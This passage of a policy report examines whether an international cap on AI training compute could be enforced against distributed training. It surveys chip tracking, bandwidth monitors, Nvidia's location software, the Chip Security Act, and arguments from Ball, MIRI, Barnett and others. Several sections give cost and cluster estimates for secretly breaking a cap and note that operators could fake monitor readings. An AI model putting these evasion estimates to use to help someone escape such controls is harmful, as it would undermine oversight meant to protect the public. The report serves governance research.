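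They also list the method's other downsides:

- The operator controls the machines and the software that measures them, so in this version faking the readings would be trivial.
- Reinforcement learning consists mostly of generating text, and some kinds of fine-tuning change only a small fraction of the weights. The limit may not stop either.
- It does nothing about a model small enough to train inside one group of chips.
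- Data could pass through channels that the monitor does not watch.
- It cannot tell which model a data centre is running.
- Loading a model breaks the limit. At 1 megabyte per second, loading DeepSeek-R1 would take more than two weeks, so inspectors would have to allow exceptions.
- A violator could accept slow links and train for longer, though Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a reasonable limit would slow training perhaps a hundredfold.

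The test was also small, with four chips and models that fit on one or two of them, and it recorded traffic only every 15 seconds. A limit for real data centres would have to be set case by case. The researchers estimate that the 72-chip node would already exceed 1 megabyte per second in normal use.

The software takes a couple of person-weeks to install, needs no new hardware and reveals little about a company's work. A 2026 project by Amodo put a similar limit on each tray of chips, using dedicated network processors. But these limits apply only to data centres that inspectors already know about. They could stop a declared site from joining a network as a node, but a secret site would have no monitor.

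### How ready the controls are

Ansari reviewed the literature from 2022 to 2026 and sorted 20 mechanisms by purpose: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. He rated the readiness of each on a four-point scale adapted from engineering's "technology readiness levels", and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Some mechanisms appear twice in the table because one version is more developed than another.

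| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud providers' records, workload classifiers in cooperative settings, power monitoring, analysis of trade data, physical inspection, refusal of cloud access, export controls, licensing based on developers' reports |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registry, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers, classifiers that resist deception, remote checks using existing security features, limits on links outside the chip, controls on chipmaking equipment |
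| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | FLOP metering on the chip, proof of training, attested workloads, the guarantee processor, built-in off-switches, remote disabling, licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Joint approval of training runs by several governments' keys, limits on links built into the chip |

His main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are among the least mature. He names on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training, and enforcement built into hardware. The mechanisms that are ready mostly let a government monitor or punish companies under its own laws, and are less useful for checking another state's compliance.

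How much the immaturity of on-chip mechanisms matters depends on the treaty. MIRI's draft would move clusters into secure facilities, where inspectors could do much of the checking in person. The immaturity matters more for small sites that no inspector visits, where the chip itself would have to report or stop working.

The timeline he cites comes from a study by Aarne and colleagues. Leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the work began at the start of 2027, the first chips would appear between mid-2028 and early 2031, and they would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari worries that governments could lose the chance to impose the controls before then. They can do so only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and China is investing heavily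 to end its dependence on those companies.

### Chips that are already in use

Rahman says most of these controls cannot be added to chips that lack the right firmware. The gap therefore lasts as long as the existing chips remain useful, though he does not say how many years that is.

Epoch AI estimates that a chip lasts three to six years. If the last chips without controls leave the factory between mid-2028 and early 2031, most would drop out of ordinary use roughly between mid-2031 and early 2037. A hidden stockpile could stay in use much longer.

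A ban could also slow the replacement of old chips with ones that have controls. The four-year estimate for deployment presumably depends on companies buying new chips at about the normal rate, which they couldn't do if a treaty cut production. Governments could speed up replacement by exchanging old chips for new ones, or they could follow MIRI's plan and bring old chips under guard.

The existing H100 has a secure area that holds a secret key, so a firmware update might let it answer location checks. NVIDIA's own monitoring software supports the H100's generation, Hopper, and the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but the cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and unaltered is available only on the newer two. The software does not support the older A100. Rahman finds that the 80-gigabyte A100 is often the best choice for a violator because it is cheap and plentiful and has a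 lot of memory for its speed. He prices it at $7,000, against $25,000 for an H100.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced the free software, called Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. A small program on the customer's machines sends information about the chips to a cloud service. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software infers the chips' location from server data and communication delays.

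On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (smaller companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia says the software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), but nobody outside the company has checked the number. If it is right, the software monitors about one in 200 of the 20 million physical AI chips that Epoch estimated were in data centres in mid-2026.

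Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or which chips it covers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has disclosed no penalties for refusing. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

These measures could make it harder for a cloud company to quietly resell chips to China, but they have little bearing on a compute cap. The requirement leaves out American owners and buyers who do not rent out chips, and Voltgrid News points out that a chip's location does not show who is renting it. Someone training in secret could also buy second-hand hardware and never install the program.

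### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would legally require chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and that July the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location checks for advanced chips.

The bill's requirements have varied. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable, relaying a release from supporters in Congress, said it would require location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the committee's version did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, accepted existing business practices as security measures, and let the Commerce Secretary waive some rules.

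By November, the Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defence act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of a pro-regulation group, who saw up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

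The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking the location or monitoring the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Its chances improved when the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final defence package, as Eastland reported in early December in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

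Because of the word "or", a company might comply by keeping good inventories. The duty also covers only exports, so it would not affect a secret network inside the United States. Its main value for a future ban would be the experience that chipmakers and officials would gain in tracking chips on a large scale.

An interim rule already in force is meant to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department issued it on 16 November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Martin reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Lau and colleagues add that a week after issuing the rule, the department put seven firms on its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose missing chips appear in Epoch's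 smuggling estimate.

### Objections and replies

An industry group that includes Nvidia first objected that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland. That objection is harder to maintain now that Nvidia requires some customers to use tracking software. Still, tracking customers who agree to it is much easier than tracking an owner who wants to avoid detection.

Resellers worry more about delay. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". He also said his company would gladly install Nvidia's software if that helped customers get approval.

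The privacy objection applies to some controls much more than others. A location check reveals roughly where a chip is, and a bandwidth monitor reveals how much data passes but not its content. A guarantee processor that monitors everything entering and leaving a chip is far more intrusive, and its supporters rely on cryptography to keep the details from inspectors. Ansari thinks there will always be some trade-off between privacy and strong verification. He also repeats a warning that an oppressive government could misuse a chip registry.

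The security objection has two parts. If a regulator can switch off chips remotely, so can anyone who steals its signing keys, and the chips might be running hospitals or banks. An owner may also be able to defeat the control, because the chip is in the owner's hands. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of opponent:

- Companies avoiding costs or paperwork would mostly attack the software, and existing security features can largely deal with that.
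- Well-funded private groups could also interfere with a chip's power supply or measure its electrical signals to extract keys.
- States could open chips and edit the circuits in a laboratory, or compromise the design or manufacture of a whole production run.

He replies that the protection does not have to be perfect. Attacking chips one at a time would be too expensive for a state that wanted thousands, and it should leave traces for inspectors to find, much as tampering with seals does in nuclear monitoring. This argument is reasonable for frontier-sized runs but less reassuring at MIRI's cap, which a violator could break with 32 altered chips. Inspectors also have to know where a chip is before they can examine it for traces.

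Sovereignty may be the hardest objection to answer. If American companies design most AI chips and an American agency issues the licences, other countries would depend on the US government to keep their computers running. China would hardly accept that, and friendly governments might not either. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI treaty body, works with its members' consent and cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

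Several governments could share control, so that stopping a chip or starting a large run would require most of them to agree. That would make it harder for one state to abuse the system, but it could also let one bloc protect its own violators by refusing to act. Ansari found no detailed design for such joint control. He rates remote disabling as speculative for political reasons, although he thinks engineers could develop it.

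## How serious do supporters and critics of a ban judge the gap to be?

Supporters of a ban who have studied the gap call it real, but most think governments could close it. Several outside researchers have called it manageable, while some critics see it as a reason to give up on limiting computation. These writers disagree partly because they worry about different things. Secretly matching the leading companies still looks very hard, but crossing a cap as low as MIRI's looks easy, and only some of them have such a cap in mind. They also disagree about the remedies, because lower registration thresholds and limits on research would affect many people who don't want to build superintelligence.

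### Critics who expect thresholds to fail

In autumn 2024 the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that training across many sites could defeat compute thresholds, which he already distrusted. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers small companies too, and officials have to raise it to spare them. Developers also learn to do more with the same computation, so the higher threshold lets stronger models through. Ball notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on important tests 18 months after it came out.

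He gave the example of a proposed American rule that would have made cloud companies check the identity of customers training large models. He expected the final rule to define "large" by computation, so anyone who wanted to avoid the check would know to divide the run among three or four data centres, or many more, and stay below the limit in each.

Ball admitted that nobody yet knew whether this would work, because a run might not be able to span data centres with different owners or mix different kinds of chips. Covenant-72B has since linked machines belonging to many participants, and Google has trained a model on two generations of its chips, so these doubts are weaker now, at least for modest runs. He also thought it unlikely that millions of people would ever train a model on their personal devices, and that still looks right.

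He concluded that officials should not assume they can control AI at all. If they try, he expects something like the "War on Drugs", in which development moves out of sight and governments have less control than before. He recommends that they prepare institutions and laws for a world where AI is widely available.

Ball was writing about ordinary regulation, where a threshold has to follow the market without burdening small firms. MIRI's cap mostly avoids that problem, because MIRI wants the cap to stay low and to cover small firms. But Ball's warning about driving work underground applies more strongly to a ban, which forbids much more. The comparison with drugs fits chips already in circulation better than new ones, since nobody can make advanced AI chips in a small hidden workshop.

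Training over slow links is also only one way around a threshold. Ansari lists four others identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a finished model, transferring abilities from a larger one, enlarging a model after its first training, and using more computation when the model runs. MIRI's separate limit on post-training addresses the first, and Aguirre's counting rule addresses the second.

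A reader who commented on Ball's article in Hyperdimensional drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The commenter argued that almost every enforceable form of AI governance works through chips, so distributed training threatens far more than thresholds. If a company refuses to do safety tests, the commenter thought it better to switch off its data centre than to jail its staff. The commenter also wrote that chips may be the only thing a treaty can reach in a dispute between countries, because ideas spread and foreign military researchers are hard to control, and that chips have no rights a government must respect.

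The commenter assumes that some developers will not comply unless somebody can force them to, whereas Ball relies much less on compulsion. Barnett supports building the means to enforce a halt, but concedes that this matters less to governments that would settle for legal liability or companies' own safety reports. The choice depends on how much assurance a government thinks it needs.

### Researchers who think it is manageable

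The calmest assessment appeared in March 2025, in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz said the fears were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier training run, even one spread over several locations, and governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Firms that rent out chips already know which customers use a lot of them, and could share that information to catch a customer who divides a run among several providers.

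According to the article, a secret builder would need sites that were still too big to hide and long fibre-optic cables, which would take conspicuous construction work to lay. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers.

This reasoning still applies well to somebody trying to match the frontier, since the largest finished run over the internet is about a thousand times smaller than the biggest runs in data centres. The point about cables has held up badly, because Covenant-72B needed only connections of 500 megabits per second or less. Transformer also expected frontier runs to keep growing, which would make the necessary chips harder to assemble in secret. That growth would not help a ban like MIRI's, because its limit is already below the frontier and would not rise.

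According to the article, its verdict could change if developers rely more on reinforcement learning. This kind of training needs less communication between chips, so developers may not need large sites or new cables. Erdil cautioned that researchers did not yet understand it well.

In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues gave a different reason not to dismiss chip controls. Low-communication methods change how people can use chips but do not reduce the number a training run needs. Large companies can copy any useful method that a volunteer network invents, and they can afford the fastest memory, which accounts for nearly half the cost of some advanced chips. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the companies and countries with the most computing power to stay ahead, and export controls to remain useful. They suggest extending the controls to memory speed and to the equipment that links chips inside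 a machine.

They worry more about how to shut models down. When a company publishes a model's weights, people who want to run it on a large scale still need specialised chips, mostly in data centres, so the authorities know where to find them. A fully decentralised network might train or run a model with nobody in charge. No such training network existed when they wrote, but several projects were aiming to build one, and start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million.

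The argument about staying ahead is sound for export controls, which succeed if they keep a rival behind, but a ban has to stop everyone from crossing a line. If the big companies had stopped training, the fact that a secret network was far behind them would be little comfort.

### Supporters who found the gap in their own plans

Ball, Transformer, and Kryś and colleagues all wrote before MIRI published its draft in November 2025. Some of the most specific criticism of that draft has come from people who want a halt.

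Rahman, of MIRI, concludes in a May 2026 study that the enforcement gap is "actively growing". He considers today's technical countermeasures insufficient. But he thinks chip registries, whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together restore governments' ability to see what is going on, though he says none of them alone would defeat a determined state.

A month earlier, MIRI had announced that the new limit on high-bandwidth memory "closes the distributed training loophole". The full study says only that the limit makes evasion more expensive and complicated, which is the fairer description. The limit does not affect the cheapest run over MIRI's cap, which needs only two clusters.

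Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, took a broader view in July 2026. They divide enforcement into three tasks:

1. Prevent the misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor.
2. Bring every new chip under monitoring.
3. Find the chips that somebody has hidden.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be able to check monitored sites and track new chips even with a low cap, though at a higher cost. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored site is doing, they can cut its power. If new chips go missing, governments can stop production at a handful of factories. Finding unmonitored sites becomes impossible as the cap falls, because small sites resemble ordinary buildings and there are many more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten's forum post *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy may have a size of training run below which governments cannot enforce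 it.

They also compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus more on monitored chips than on hidden ones. Two, including Aguirre's, list no measures for detecting hidden sites. Only MIRI's draft would move existing chips into monitored facilities, so MIRI has taken the problem more seriously than most.

If the second task succeeds, the search for hidden chips is needed only once, when the agreement starts. After that, a violator's stock could shrink but not grow. However, Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis. Factories would presumably keep selling those, so a network built from them could still grow.

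Some supporters have also lost confidence in particular controls. Ansari quotes a proposal for a global "pause button" on AI computing that describes the long-term value of limits on the links between chips as "increasingly questionable" because distributed training is improving so fast.

### How Barnett thinks the dangers compound

In a paper published in August 2026, Barnett examines whether governments could still halt AI development if they later decided they had to, rather than whether they should halt it now. He describes 15 developments that could take that option away, in four groups: governments lose track of hardware, training thresholds stop working, somebody creates a dangerous model, or a halt becomes politically impossible. Distributed training belongs to the second group. He thinks it would be difficult to reverse, and continued progress in algorithms almost impossible.

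He also sets out which developments would cause or worsen others. These are the links that involve distributed training:

| Development | Effect |
|---|---|
| Governments cannot track existing or new chips | More hardware is available for a distributed run |
| Algorithms keep improving | The same scattered chips can train a stronger model |
| Restrictions on research fail | Better methods for distributed training may follow directly |
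| Distributed training improves | Somebody may create a dangerous model; algorithmic progress does more damage; states are likelier to refuse inspections |

Rahman's figures show how much better algorithms could reduce the cost of distributed training. His largest run costs $3.8 billion, and its quality-adjusted compute is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year, an equally good model would need only about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP two years later, which the seven-cluster run exceeds with $6.3 million of hardware. The cost would fall about 600-fold while the computation needed fell only ninefold, because small networks waste much less than large ones. If algorithms improved by 50 per cent a year, the rate Rahman assumes under a treaty, the same model would cost between $91 million and $441 million. These sums assume that new algorithms work as well over slow links as in a data centre,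 which they may not.

Barnett also explains that a single success could matter a great deal because running a frontier model takes only a few chips, though training it may take 10,000 or 100,000. The weights of the best open models fill about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and training leaves many copies on different machines. No government could prove to a rival that it had deleted them all. Once a dangerous model existed, a halt would therefore have to restrict running models too, which is much harder than restricting training.

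He would respond to better distributed training in steps. Governments could first limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, then reduce the permitted size of those clusters. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent violator might disguise it. Alternatively, they could give the job to intelligence agencies.

Barnett gives no probabilities for these developments. His table shows how they contribute to one another, but not which is most likely or how strong each link is. His advice to act early depends on the claim that nobody will recognise the point of no return until after it has passed. He does have some evidence that the time to act is running out, since AI companies, including Google, keep publishing research on distributed training.

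### Those who want training that nobody controls

For some developers, the whole purpose of distributed training is to escape the control of governments and large companies. Long (2024) set out this view for Pluralis in July 2024, in *Decentralized Training Looms*. He fears that a few enormous companies will own the most valuable models, and he wants a publicly owned, uncensored competitor. He argues that a network of consumer machines would guarantee people access to a good model, let researchers outside the big companies experiment with it, and use hardware that otherwise sits idle.

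Long expects such a network to eventually produce the best models, because it could gather more computing power than any company. His evidence is Bitcoin, whose miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times the power he calculated for the H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. But mining equipment cannot train models, and Pluralis attracted only about 1,700 graphics cards to its 2025 run.

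Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralised AI, although they take no side on whether it is good overall. Cheap models with many owners could keep people and countries from depending on a few suppliers. Training could also use private data, such as conversations or car telemetry, without the data's owners handing it over.

MIRI also fears concentrated power. Scher and colleagues think that if a private company built a controllable superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. They would rather nobody built one until researchers know how to make it safe. Long's proposal works only if the models are not the danger, and he left the effects on safety to later writing. People in the field recognise that nobody could switch off a truly decentralised network, but Kryś and colleagues say they have no clear solution.

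MIRI's draft would allow some of what Long wants but make his larger goal illegal. Many of the small projects he suggests as first steps, such as adapting an existing speech model for voice cloning, should take far less than 10^22 FLOP and need no permission.

### What changes the verdict

| Source | Who might evade the rules | What has to be prevented | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperdimensional, autumn 2024 | Cloud customers | Large runs that officials cannot see | Thresholds will not last |
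| Transformer, March 2025 | Large companies or a secret builder | Hidden training at the frontier | Not a serious problem yet |
| Kryś and colleagues, July 2025 | Cloud customers and volunteer networks | Loss of oversight and of the power to shut models down | Chip controls still matter, but oversight gets harder |
| Rahman, May 2026 | A well-funded developer | Any run above a legal threshold | Serious, but governments can close the gap |
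| Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026 | Anyone with a hidden site | Any hidden site large enough to break the agreement | Finding hidden chips fails first as the cap falls |
| Barnett, August 2026 | Anyone, including states | Even one dangerous model | One of 15 ways to lose the option of a halt |

The height of the cap makes the most difference. Koopmanschap and Barten found strict caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP in the proposals they compared. A handful of people could break a 10^24 cap with two small clusters. Only a state or a very large company could break a 10^27 cap, and it would do better with a few big hidden sites than with thousands of tiny ones. But the higher cap also lets developers openly use a thousand times more computation, so although it would be easy to enforce, it would not stop the models that worry somebody who thinks the danger starts at 10^25 FLOP.

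A state is harder to stop than a company at any of these levels because it can hide a few sites of 1,000 chips and train efficiently at each, without relying on slow links between them. Distributed training matters more for companies hiding from their own governments and for volunteers, who may have no other way to combine their machines.

The seriousness of the gap also depends on how long a ban lasts and when it starts. A one-year pause would end before Rahman's two small clusters reached 10^24 FLOP, which would take them about 15 months, but MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on limiting what known data centres can do, estimates that developers would need at least a year to invent training methods that get round such limits, if they could do it at all. Governments might use that year to build sturdier controls.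 The essay adds that "all bets are off" if the agreement starts once AI is rapidly speeding up AI research.

The last question is how capable a model must be to be dangerous. Kryś and colleagues would judge a decentralised model by how much harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do. They think governments may not need to intervene if such models stay far behind the frontier and defences improve. By that test, Covenant-72B, which performs about as well as a model from 2023, gives little cause for alarm. Barnett sets a much lower bar, counting any model that substantially speeds up dangerous AI research or that somebody could modify to do so. MIRI argues that the cap should be low because nobody knows where the danger starts.

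### Lower registration thresholds

If small clusters create the gap, the obvious remedy is to require registration of smaller clusters. A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would exempt workstations and standard eight-chip servers.

That would change if the threshold fell to 5, as it would after one more year of threefold algorithmic progress. Every university department or company with a standard eight-chip H100 server would then have to register it, and under MIRI's plan might have to move the chips to a monitored facility.

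The gain would be modest. Four clusters of five H100s, with about $1 million of hardware, could still perform 10^24 FLOP in Rahman's two years. Each could hold a model of only about 28 billion parameters, so the trained model would be roughly as good as one an efficient site could train with half the computation. The violator would need two more sites than before, and perhaps a few more people who might reveal the violation. For this gain, a government would have to trace many more legitimate owners. Barnett acknowledges that lower thresholds make tracking harder and more intrusive. He thinks governing AI through chips would probably become infeasible if one gaming card could train a dangerous model.

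MIRI defends the rules by saying that they restrict training and would not stop people from using powerful chips for physics simulations, graphics or running existing models. Owners could still do this work, but they would have to register a covered cluster, and probably give up physical possession of it, whatever they used it for.

Barnett suggests acting earlier, by limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large cloud companies. Small users would still have access to chips, and governments would have fewer places to watch. But universities and small firms would lose the independence of owning their machines, and the big cloud companies would become even more powerful, which is almost exactly what Long wants to prevent.

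Limits on home internet connections would affect far more people. Rahman calculates that even a 10^25 FLOP run needs less than 40 megabits per second at each site, while the average American connection uploads at 57. To seriously hinder a violator, a limit would have to slow ordinary connections well below their present speeds, and he rejects the idea as politically unpalatable.

### Restricting research

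Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think a halt would fail without it, for three reasons:

- Steady progress would keep shrinking the cluster that inspectors need to monitor, until even home computers became dangerous.
- Some advances arrive suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, or nearly two years' worth of progress at once. Another such jump could undermine the treaty with little warning.
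- A completely different approach to AI might need far less computation than today's methods, in which case a compute cap would not stop it.

The restrictions would cover research that leads towards superintelligence and research that makes the agreement harder to verify, including work on distributed training. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and hopes the effect outside AI would be negligible. The draft exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the two from MIRI include monitoring where AI researchers work.

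MIRI proposes enforcing the rules through interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest forbidden research. Scher and colleagues point to existing limits on research into nuclear and chemical weapons. Barnett adds that there are few top researchers, so a government might struggle to recruit them unnoticed for a secret programme.

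He also acknowledges several ways enforcement could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. States may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes, and a state with no such programme would find it hard to prove that it has none. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, rules for human researchers will achieve much less.

Research on distributed training is particularly awkward to restrict. The main methods are already public, so a rule could only slow further improvements. Google uses the same ideas to keep training when chips fail, and related methods let organizations such as hospitals and phone companies train a shared model without pooling their data. A rule broad enough to cover every technique useful for evading a cap would also restrict much legitimate engineering. Even studying how to enforce a cap can help people evade it. Rahman released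 his simulator so that officials could test their rules, but it also finds the cheapest hardware for breaking them.

The broadest objection is that tracking chips, supervising training and watching researchers would give governments tools for repression. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misuse and propose to limit it by defining the powers narrowly, sharing control among countries and making the system transparent. They also note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

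Supporters of a halt mainly reply that a race to superintelligence threatens freedom more than enforcement would, because the winner could gain unrivalled economic and military power. That will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. People who do not will see real restrictions on research and ownership, imposed to prevent something that may never happen. Some supporters also argue that countries could avoid having to choose between surveillance and danger by agreeing to stop making chips and algorithms more efficient well before home computers became dangerous. In their view, this would leave decades to develop ways to check computers without invading privacy.
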